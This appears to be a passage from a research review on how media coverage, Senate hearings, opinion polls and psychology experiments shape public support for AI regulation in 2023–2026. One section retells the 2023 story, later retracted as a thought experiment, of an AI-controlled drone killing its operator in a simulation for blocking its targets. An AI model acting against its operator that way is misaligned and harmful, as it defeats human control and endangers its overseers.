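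The political scientist Jeffrey Berry, the sociologist Sarah Sobieraj and their assistants coded political commentary on cable television, talk radio and blogs over ten weeks in 2009 for insults, mockery, gross exaggeration and similar behaviour. Every television episode in the sample contained at least one example, as did almost 99 per cent of the radio programmes. Conservative programmes used more of it, though liberal ones also used plenty. In *The Outrage Industry* (2014), Berry and Sobieraj attribute the style mainly to commercial incentives, since it is cheap to produce and attracts loyal audiences. Their count doesn't show whether the hosts' claims were accurate.

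None of this establishes that the programmes change anyone's mind. Conservatives choose conservative radio, so Limbaugh's listeners would have agreed with him more than other people did even if he had persuaded none of them. In a 2000 article, David Barker and Kathleen Knight tried to get round this problem by comparing the subjects Limbaugh often attacked with those he seldom mentioned. They found that his regular listeners agreed with him most on the subjects he attacked often. That suggests some persuasion, because listeners who were already conservative should have been about as conservative on the subjects he seldom mentioned. But Limbaugh may also have picked the subjects on which he knew his audience felt strongly.

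Stronger evidence comes from cases where something other than viewers' preferences determined what they watched. Fox News began in 1996, and local cable companies added it at different times. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared 9,256 towns and estimated that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns that received the channel. In 2020 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox viewers, chosen at random from a larger group, to watch CNN for a month. These viewers learned different facts and changed some of their opinions, but most of the change had faded two months after the payments stopped.

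So partisan media can change opinions, at least a little and for a while. An effect of half a percentage point could decide a close election but would barely reduce a large public majority for AI rules. These studies were about parties and candidates, though. People have weaker loyalties on AI policy, which might make them easier to persuade, but nobody seems to have tested this with a real broadcast. Repetition may make a claim more believable even without an argument, since people in laboratory experiments tend to rate statements they have seen or heard before as more true.

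### Six Senate hearings on AI

Congressional hearings resemble talk shows in that a chairman decides whom to invite and news programmes use the best exchanges. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI that a Senate judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted about 15 hours of testimony by theme, in passages of around three lines. Industry witnesses and senators kept returning to three ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it to protect American values.

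Leach's best evidence is that qualifications were dropped from one hearing to the next. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems couldn't. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. A senator who thinks such cures are almost here will consider any delay more harmful than Altman's testimony implied.

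The argument that senators got these ideas from industry is weaker. William Dally of Nvidia told the third hearing that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used much the same cliché at the first hearing, four months earlier, so he can't have got it from Dally's testimony. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that developers of the most advanced models should need a licence, a far stricter rule than anything California later enacted, though Congress never passed it. That proposal counts against Leach's conclusion that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider slowing AI or limiting the companies' power, although Blumenthal did say that a pause was not going to happen.

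Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the paper classifies only eight of the 21 simply as industry. Another five combine industry work with something else, or once did, so 13 have some industry connection. Three of the eight ran companies that produce synthetic voices or detect fake recordings, and their interests may differ from OpenAI's. The witnesses at the final hearing were former insiders and other critics of the companies. One researcher seems to have done all the coding, and the paper doesn't report how often each theme appeared, so it can show that the three ideas were present but not that they dominated.

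Supporters of restrictions also talked about enormous benefits from AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, told the subcommittee that general AI would be worth $14 quadrillion or more, the largest number in the study. Leach objects that Russell didn't explain the figure to the senators. Russell's book *Human Compatible* does derive a similar figure from the value of giving everyone a comfortable Western standard of living, but it assumes that AI can deliver this, and the senators had no chance to examine that assumption.

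### News, podcasts and a telephone call

There are few good counts of how the media cover AI. For one of the more careful ones, J. Scott Brennen and two colleagues at Oxford examined 760 articles from six British news outlets in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60 per cent were about companies' products, announcements or plans, and a third of the sources worked in industry, about twice the share from universities. The study predates ChatGPT and almost all the laws in dispute, so it has no data on how reporters handled SB 1047 or the 2026 slowdown.

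No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have examined podcasts and television talk shows on the scale of the climate research. Nobody can say with confidence which guests these programmes favour, which frames are most common, or how often hosts challenge false claims. Counting these things would be fairly easy because many podcasts publish transcripts. Researchers could list the guests, note their financial interests, and compare what they say about a law with its text.

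Until someone does this, there are only individual episodes to go by. A striking one took place at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei published his call for slower development. *All-In* is a podcast by four technology investors, one of whom, David Sacks, became President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025. Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was on stage and put him on speakerphone. According to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), the President called the growing concern about AI a hoax and said that a slowdown would only benefit China. Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir." Asianet Newsable reported that the audience applauded.

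Neither account mentions anyone on stage questioning the President, though both are short and may have left it out. A challenge was unlikely because Huang sells chips that a slowdown might leave unsold, the hosts invest in technology, and people rarely interrupt a president on the phone. The applause came from people who had chosen to attend an investors' conference, so it is very weak evidence of public opinion. It is also unclear whether the call persuaded anyone, because Trump had already made the same claims in his own posts.

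Other events included more debate. The next day, Amodei repeated his case for a slowdown at Dreamforce, a business conference in San Francisco, and Huang advised companies there to "run as fast as you can". But both ran companies with a great deal of money at stake, and much of the reporting also relied on people in that position. Slashdot's summary of the dispute gave the views of 11 people, at least six of whom led companies that build AI or sell the chips for it. None was a legislator or an independent evaluator, although Amodei was asking for evaluators and laws. This summary is only one example, but the pattern is similar to what Brennen's group found in 2018.

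### Alarming claims spread too

The media also exaggerate the dangers of AI. In 2023 many outlets reported that a drone controlled by AI had killed its operator in an American military simulation because the operator kept stopping it from destroying its targets. The story came from a talk by an Air Force colonel at a conference in London. Within days he explained that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Like the volcano claim, the story had a respectable source and could be retold in a sentence, but the colonel's quick correction made it much easier for reporters to drop.

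Companies and campaigners can both benefit from frightening stories. Timnit Gebru, who formerly helped lead Google's AI ethics research, argues that companies encourage fears of extinction to avoid discussing present harms such as autonomous weapons. The investor Michael Burry called the 2026 warnings hype ahead of share sales, though a financial motive alone wouldn't make them false.

Exaggerated warnings can help the opposition years later. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research director, held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Headlines called it too dangerous to release. OpenAI published the full model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. After Amodei called for a slowdown in 2026, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, reminded his followers that Amodei had thought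 GPT-2 too dangerous to publish, and told them to laugh at him now as well. A mistaken warning about a weak model in 2019 is poor evidence about far stronger models seven years later, but the joke is funny and takes less time to tell than the explanation of why OpenAI was cautious.

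## Surveys: what the general public wants

Pollsters have found no mass backlash against AI restrictions in the United States. In the summer of 2026, about one in twelve Americans thought the government had done too much to regulate AI, while about two-thirds thought it had done too little.

### The polls of 2026

Those figures come from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which includes direct questions about regulation. Pollsters more often ask whether AI is moving too fast, as in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The table also includes NBC's exit poll from the November election, as NDTV Profit reported it.

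| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63%, right pace 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Economist/YouGov, May | Americans | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 71% |
| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adults | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
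| AP-NORC, October | Adults | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| NBC exit poll, November | Voters | Will AI harm society more than it helps? | Two-thirds said it would |

Annenberg's question is the better test of a backlash, because someone can think AI is moving too fast and still dislike every proposed bill. But it doesn't show which rules people have in mind. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. An annual audit of a frontier developer might help keep AI under human control, but it would do little for the Minnesota truck driver who told the pollsters he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks.

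In Annenberg's survey, 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Most of the gap exists because more Republicans were content with the present amount of regulation (31 per cent, against 12 per cent of Democrats). Hostility to rules explains hardly any of it, since 9 per cent of Republicans and 8 per cent of Democrats said the government had done too much.

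Many of these people want the government to regulate AI but don't trust it to do so well. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of adults in Pew's February survey had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 59 per cent doubted that companies would act responsibly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become more sceptical of the government than Republicans were. Opponents of a bill might therefore persuade more people by arguing that it is badly written than by opposing regulation itself.

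Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72 per cent of 1,001 voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the poll, favours caution. Its question also differed from those in later polls, so the lower figures of 2026 don't mean that people have become less worried. When pollsters repeated their own questions, they found that worry had grown. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found 63 per cent of voters extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 per cent in April 2025.

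### Making people choose

Ordinary polls let people favour both safety and innovation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) made people choose between them, in a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. Participants compared two policy packages at a time and picked one. A computer assembled the packages at random from a short list of features. Each package had a purpose (protecting people from AI harms, or promoting innovation), an author (government or technology firms) and a level (national or international).

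Each respondent judged nine pairs of packages. She might have had to choose between a safety package written by technology firms and an innovation package written by her government. If she liked both safety and government control, she had to give one up. A computer mixed the features at random, so the researchers could compare all the safety packages with all the innovation packages and expect the other features to even out.

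People picked safety packages 12 percentage points more often than innovation packages (about 56 per cent of the time against 44). But in about 43 per cent of pairs, both packages had the same purpose. Allowing for those pairs, people chose safety over innovation about 60 per cent of the time, a clear preference, though about 40 per cent of choices still went to innovation. A package's author and level mattered only about a quarter as much as its purpose.

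| Country | Average support for regulating AI (1 to 7) | Purpose | Author | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Leans to safety, not significant | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
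| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety, less strongly | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety, less strongly | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Leans to safety, just short of significant | No clear preference | International |

Lundgren and Tallberg write that citizens of all seven countries prefer safety, which slightly overstates the results for China and India. Those two results are statistically significant only without weighting the samples to match each country's population, and the weighted figures are more conservative.

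The packages covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and the preference for safety was about equally strong in all three. People wanted governments to write the rules for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference about who should write them for the workplace. Support for international rules was strongest for warfare.

No package included a drawback, such as a later cure or a more expensive subscription. The experiment therefore shows that people rank safety above innovation as an aim, but not how much innovation they would give up for it. It also didn't cover the duties that laws like SB 53 impose on developers of the largest models.

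### Who opposes restrictions

Opponents are too few for pollsters to describe well. Annenberg's survey included only about 110. People who hadn't used AI in the past month were more likely than heavy users to say the government had done too much (13 per cent compared with 6 per cent), even though heavy users might be expected to protect something they enjoy. The spring survey, with mostly the same respondents, had a similar pattern. Some non-users may dislike regulation of any kind, though the survey can't confirm this.

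Answers to that question vary little by age. Twelve per cent of people aged 30 to 49 said "too much", compared with 5 to 9 per cent in the other age groups. In its December poll, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development of AI and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, which had more support among voters under 30 than among those over 65. But when Fox asked in May 2026 how urgent AI regulation was, 69 per cent of under-30s called it extremely or very urgent, compared with 84 per cent of over-65s. Younger voters may worry more about AI but expect less from the government.

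In the December poll, men, Republicans and conservatives were more likely than women, Democrats and liberals to choose speed, but most people in every group chose care. About one voter in ten wanted no regulation.

Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* found that 54 per cent of voters in households earning $100,000 or more had a favourable view of AI, against 43 per cent of all voters. But people who like AI don't necessarily oppose rules. In the seven-country study, support for regulation rose with income and education, though the preference for safety over innovation was about 8.5 points weaker among people with high incomes, high education and professional jobs than among people with none of the three. Most legislators, donors and journalists belong to the first group, so they may underestimate how much other people care about safety.

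### Hope and fear in a German survey

People who oppose a particular AI law may still want AI to be regulated. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. Nine in ten respondents wanted legal requirements for AI, as did 73 per cent of those who thought the EU's planned rules were too strict.

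The researchers built a Bayesian network, a map of which survey answers help predict one another. It can suggest how people arrive at an opinion, but a survey taken once can't prove what caused what. Among people who saw AI as a risk, support for legal requirements depended on their politics and their view of the EU's rules. About 95 per cent of left-leaning voters in this group wanted such requirements, against 87 per cent of right-leaning ones. Among people who saw AI as an opportunity, politics had no direct link to support, which depended only on whether they thought the EU's rules were appropriate.

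If that is right, a campaigner could win over optimists by showing that a rule is well designed, while party loyalty would also sway the fearful. But the evidence about optimists is weak. Cremaschi and colleagues report that no other answer explained any of the variation in optimists' support, which is hard to reconcile with a link to their view of the EU's rules. The two groups also overlap, because people who saw both risk and opportunity were counted in both.

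### What people would give up

Survey respondents give up nothing by agreeing to a rule. Rowland reported in *Most Americans Want Government To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* on an April 2025 poll in which 64 per cent of 2,527 voters wanted regulation. David Byler, the pollster's head of research, said that for someone with an ordinary job, "you don't lose anything by regulating AI".

Support has held up in the few questions that named a downside. In the 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent of adults wanted to keep safety rules even if AI might develop more slowly as a result. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute gave voters five versions of the argument that America should build superintelligent AI before China does, and a majority rejected each one, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. But slower progress and a stronger China are losses to the country, and few people can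 tell what they would lose personally.

The public may want things that conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that most wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, and most thought America must develop it faster than China. Both are possible if China slows down too. If it doesn't, some of these people would have to choose between the two, and the survey doesn't show which they would pick.

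This support might be most vulnerable to the claim that restrictions delay cures. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57 per cent of adults expected AI to benefit medical research and 16 per cent expected it to do harm. Medical research was the only one of the 13 areas in the spring and summer surveys where more people expected good than harm.

### How wording moves the answers

In a July 2024 poll, the AI Policy Institute told Californians that SB 1047 would require safety tests of advanced AI and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken proper precautions. Fifty-nine per cent supported the bill and 20 per cent opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which was fighting the bill, told respondents in its own poll that SB 1047 would create a new state agency, could cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines, and might drive jobs out of California. Of those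 respondents, 28 per cent supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it.

The Chamber's question misstated the rule, since the bill applied only to developers that spent many millions of dollars on a single model. The Institute's description was more accurate but mentioned no drawbacks. Legislators could have quoted whichever poll supported their position, but neither measured a settled opinion, because probably few Californians had heard of SB 1047 before a pollster described it to them.

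Smaller changes in question wording matter too. Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 21 per cent chose "too far" in a question about government regulation of AI, far more than the 8 per cent who told Annenberg that the government had done too much. Bevan describes Pew's question as a judgement on what the government had already done, but Pew asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far or not far enough. Someone can fear excessive regulation in future without thinking there is too much now.

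Polls on preemption can also seem to conflict when their results are compatible, because people may want the federal government to lead on AI without wanting to stop the states from acting in the meantime. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52 per cent wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15 per cent preferred the states, which seems to favour a single national law. But Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports a poll for Demand Progress, a group that opposes preemption, in which 61 per cent of Democrats were less inclined to vote for Democrats in Congress who would block state AI laws.

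### A majority with other priorities

When Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters in June for their two most important issues, 4 per cent included AI and 46 per cent included the cost of living. Blue Rose Research (2026) had ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January, although AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

A minority can prevail over a majority that cares less. Suppose that of 1,000 voters, 680 want stricter AI rules and 80 want looser ones, and that 2 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second would change their vote over the issue. A legislator who sides with the majority would lose 24 votes, while one who sides with the minority would lose about 14.

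Voters who defend AI probably don't feel this strongly. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 17 per cent of adults in an October 2026 poll called AI extremely bad for society and 2 per cent called it extremely good. The minority with the strongest motive is more likely to be the industry's donors, who may be able to block a bill by persuading a few senators, even if few voters agree with them.

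The November election made AI harder for politicians to ignore. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choices. In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 people, only about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor (Boston 25 News, *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies*, 2026). About nine in ten said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor. The AI figure is still far above Echelon's 4 per cent, partly because AP respondents rated issues separately and could call any number of them crucial.

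Much of the new public feeling about AI concerned data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that they were a major factor for over half of voters, and that large majorities didn't want one in their community. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 per cent, which could be due to chance. These results don't show that voters were demanding safety audits.

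In a syndicated story that NDTV Profit republished, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted that members of Congress would fear voters more than the industry's money. That fear may make them less willing to oppose AI rules in public, but it doesn't remove the obstacles to passing them. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats will have 56, and President Trump can veto any bill that passes.

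## Experiments: why refuted arguments keep their hold

The claims about volcanoes and DDT persisted for decades after they were refuted. Psychologists have offered several explanations for this and tested most of them by asking people to read a short text and answer questions a few minutes later. Many of the texts were about speed limits, guns or an imaginary warehouse fire. Experiments on arguments about AI are more recent and leave large gaps.

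### Resisting a rule that might not happen

Reactance is the urge to resist a loss of freedom, often by valuing the freedom more once someone threatens it. Psychologists have also found the opposite reaction, in which people talk themselves into liking restrictions they can't escape. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suggested that how people react depends on how certain the restriction is.

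Researchers told 76 undergraduates that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some students also read that the government would definitely lower the limits. Others read that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for the change, which was likely. A control group read nothing more. Students who thought the law was certain liked lower limits more than the control group did, while those who thought it was only likely liked them less, though this second difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Both effects came from students who drove often, and in that group they were fairly large (about 0.4 in standardised units in each direction).

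In a second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a mobile phone while driving. People who thought the ban was certain cared less about using a phone at the wheel, and people who thought it might fail cared more, even when the chance of failure was small. The half who read that the ban would apply in India showed neither reaction.

The second experiment had eight groups of only about 32 people each, so the results need support from larger studies. Laurin published three field studies in 2018 that support half of the theory. San Franciscans, for example, viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles on city property more favourably just after it took effect than just before. Attention also seems to matter. Laurin, Kay and colleagues found in *Response to restrictive policies* (2013) that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nobody drew their attention to the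 restriction.

If the theory is right, a state AI law that Congress might override should provoke more resistance than one that everyone expects to last. The campaign for preemption could then sustain opposition just by keeping an override possible. But people in the experiments reacted only to restrictions on themselves, and hardly anyone trains frontier models. Reactance might explain the anger of developers, or of subscribers waiting for an upgrade, but not why someone who has never written code would believe that SB 1047 was going to send programmers to jail.

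The seat-belt interlock is hard to reconcile with the theory, because drivers revolted against a rule already in force. Perhaps they never saw it as permanent, since a mechanic could disconnect the device and Congress could abolish the rule. But that explanation could be made to fit any revolt, so researchers need to measure how permanent people think a rule is before observing how they react.

### Doubting the danger because of the remedy

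People sometimes doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this in *Solution Aversion* by showing Americans a scientific statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century, together with a remedy. When the remedy was government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, 22 per cent of Republicans believed the forecast. When it was free-market innovation in green technology, 55 per cent did. The remedy made no difference to whether Democrats believed the forecast. Campbell said in Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) that the cure can be "more immediately threatening than the problem".

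Liberals reacted similarly on gun control. According to Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014), they worried more about violent intruders when they read that gun control would reduce such violence than when they read that it would increase it.

Campbell and Kay called for larger samples. With 30 Republicans in each group, for instance, a measured gap of 33 points could reflect a true gap of anywhere from about 10 to 56. A larger experiment, reported in 2015 by Yale law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues, supports the general idea. It involved 3,000 people in the United States and England. Those who first read about geoengineering (cooling the planet by technical means) were less politically divided over the evidence for climate change than those who first read about limits on emissions.

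Nobody seems to have run this experiment on AI. Researchers could easily do so by giving people the same warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks and varying whether the proposed remedy is a federal licence, an annual audit or better defensive software. If belief in the danger rose as the remedy became milder, some people who call the danger a hoax would really be objecting to the licence. More evidence about cyberattacks would do little to persuade them, but a less intrusive rule might do more.

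Suspicion is also reasonable when someone announces a danger and a remedy together. If a group has wanted to break up large technology companies for years and then says that AI risk requires it, it is sensible to check the group's evidence more carefully. But it is a mistake to treat dislike of the remedy as evidence about the risk.

### Loyalty to a group

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested whether people who are good with numbers are less likely to misread evidence for political reasons. They gave 1,111 Americans a table of invented results and asked what it showed. The table was about a skin cream for some participants and, with the same numbers, about a ban on carrying concealed handguns for others.

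In one version, crime fell in 223 cities with a ban and rose in 75, while it fell in 107 cities without a ban and rose in 21. The cities without a ban did better, since crime fell in 84 per cent of them and in 75 per cent of those with a ban. The ban can still seem to work because 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the labels reversed, so the percentages favoured the ban.

People who were good at maths interpreted the skin-cream table correctly more often, as expected. On the gun table, they did well mainly when the right answer suited their politics. They were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it was politically welcome than when it was unwelcome, compared with 25 points for people who were worse at maths. Kahan and his colleagues found that polarisation was greater among the most numerate, and concluded that people use their ability selectively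 to defend what their group believes.

Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the numeracy part of the result. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* reports that participants reasoned in politically biased ways, but that those best at maths were not the most biased. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several more studies that did not find the effect, including a preregistered replication from 2021 and a 2023 experiment designed to correct the faults of earlier ones. In emails printed in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that a study with a different design and fewer, less varied participants shouldn't count as a failed replication. This objection is fair for a small study but becomes less convincing as null results accumulate.

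The simpler finding, that people more readily accept evidence they welcome, is much better established, though it doesn't always involve group loyalty. Someone with good reasons to think that gun bans work should hesitate to give up that belief because of one table, much as a scientist might doubt a single surprising result.

So far, this mechanism has had little chance to operate through the mainstream parties on AI. Few people in either party think the government has regulated AI too much. Lundgren and Tallberg found that political ideology did not predict support for AI regulation in their seven-country survey. Identity probably matters more in smaller groups where a view on AI is part of belonging, such as effective accelerationists and the people they mock.

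### Repetition and correction

In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino tested whether repetition alone makes a claim seem truer. They asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements at three sessions, two weeks apart. The average rating of the twenty statements that appeared every time rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of new statements stayed about the same. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and her colleagues found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what people already knew.

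This effect has replicated well. In a preregistered study published in 2021, Emma Henderson and two colleagues analysed answers from 567 people. On average, participants rated the truth of repeated statements at 4.52 out of 7 and new ones at 4.14. The difference was largest straight after the first exposure and much smaller, but still present, after a month.

Corrections have the opposite problem, because people may keep relying on the old claim after they accept that it is false. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said that the cupboard had been empty. Many readers understood the correction but still mentioned the paint when asked what might have caused the thick smoke. They did so less often if the correction came with evidence of another cause,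 such as arson.

This suggests a better way to answer some false claims about SB 1047. Saying only that the bill would not jail careless developers leaves people wondering why anyone thought it would. It probably helps to add that the claim came from misreading a clause about perjury.

Corrections usually make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2020 Nathan Walter and his colleagues combined 30 studies of political fact-checks, with more than 20,000 participants, and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, which means that the average person who saw a fact-check had more accurate beliefs than about 61 per cent of those who didn't. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and found that the fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most of the effects were still detectable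 after two weeks.

Fear of strengthening a false claim is a poor reason to leave it unanswered. Researchers used to worry that corrections would backfire. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction about weapons in Iraq became more convinced that the weapons had existed. But when Wood and Porter tried to produce the same reaction on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, they found no backfire.

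People can accept a correction without changing their opinion. When Nyhan, Reifler, Porter and Wood corrected statements Donald Trump made in the 2016 campaign, his supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him hardly changed. A voter may likewise learn that SB 1047 exempted small start-ups and still oppose it, which can be consistent if start-ups were never the main reason for the opposition.

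Corrections can also wear off quickly. John Carey and his colleagues found that fact-checks about Covid-19 reduced false beliefs in the United States, Britain and Canada, but the improvement did not last from one round of the survey to the next, even for people who had seen several fact-checks. If a newspaper corrects a claim once and a radio host repeats it every week, the host has an advantage even though the correction works at first.

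### When someone answers back

Most framing experiments show people a single argument. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked Americans whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. 85 per cent said yes when the question began by mentioning free speech, compared with 45 per cent when it began with the risk of violence. But few people hear just one argument about a prominent issue. When Sniderman and Theriault presented opposing frames together, people tended to go back to the answer that matched their own values.

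In a 2007 article, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman examined this competition more closely by giving adults and students different combinations of arguments about limits on urban growth. Other people had already rated how persuasive each argument was. A strong argument for limits was that they preserve open space, and a strong one against them was that they make housing more expensive. Two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled each other out, while a strong argument outweighed a weak one. An argument's strength mattered more than how often people heard it.

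"Strong" here means only that people found an argument persuasive and relevant. A false claim that AI audits will delay cancer drugs could be a very strong frame. A correct reply about the difference between an audit and a pause in training might be a weak one, because people have to think about the details of a law to follow it.

The timing of a rebuttal also matters. Chong and Druckman reported in 2010 that opposing messages cancelled out when people read them together. When the messages were days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought hard about the first message were more likely to stick with it. A rebuttal that arrives a month late may therefore work quite well on casual readers but have little effect on the activists who repeat the claim.

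### What happens when the argument is about AI

The largest recent experiment on arguments about AI dealt with jobs and growth. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read either an invented politician's statement about AI and automation or no statement, then said whether politicians should intervene.

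| Statement | Prediction and promise | Change in demand for intervention, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Higher productivity and new jobs; policies to promote AI | −2.6 |
| Balanced | Both gains and losses possible; promotion and protection | +4.0 |
| Pessimistic | Fewer jobs and worse conditions; policies to protect workers | +6.7 |

Without a statement, 64 per cent wanted intervention, and a clear majority of the optimistic group still did. If the two opposing arguments had been equally influential, the balanced statement should have moved opinion by about 2 points. It moved opinion 4 points towards the pessimists, though the difference between the expected and actual shifts could be due to chance.

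The question was also very broad, because "intervention" could mean a subsidy as well as a restriction. On specific policies, the optimistic statement raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 points, but it didn't lower support for constraints on large technology companies, and if anything raised it slightly.

Battiston and colleagues also invited people to support real petitions on Change.org. The optimistic statement reduced the share who said they would sign any petition by 3 percentage points, mainly because fewer chose the pessimistic one. This could help an industry that wants to block a bill, since it doesn't need to recruit supporters if enough of its opponents fail to act. But the effect was on what people said they would do, and few followed through. Around 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a petition, and only about 3 per cent did.

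Two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. With about 750 people in each group, they could easily have missed an effect of 2.6 points, but they would probably have detected the pessimistic statement's 6.7-point effect if it had persisted at full size.

Other arguments about AI's benefits have had mixed results. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about good or bad effects of AI on the environment. The positive message lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. This is direct evidence that describing AI's benefits can reduce support for AI rules, at least for the duration of a survey.

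No published experiment seems to have isolated the claim that AI restrictions delay medical cures, a favourite argument of opponents. American researchers came closest in May 2024, when they gave people a mock news article about AI's promised benefits, including better diagnosis and treatment and gains in jobs, safety and education. Readers became more favourable to AI, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but were no less likely to want federal regulation. A matching article about risks raised support for regulation by 0.21 points. The researchers excluded anyone who spent under 30 seconds on an article, so the remaining readers may have been more attentive than the control group.

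The article never claimed that a rule would delay a treatment, and that claim may be far more persuasive than a general promise of better medicine. A proper test would tell some people that a restriction will delay a cancer drug, give others the same claim with a rebuttal, and ask both groups about an annual audit and a long pause in separate questions. The delay argument is reasonable against the pause, so the interesting result would be how many people also apply it to the audit.

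Rivalry with China has had more attention, but mostly in polls. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an early experiment in which Americans read news articles that either urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China or warned about an arms race. The articles changed opinions little, and the researchers asked about military investment, not safety rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. That suggests most voters aren't persuaded by the argument, but because the poll gave everyone the same question, it can't show how many changed their minds because of it.

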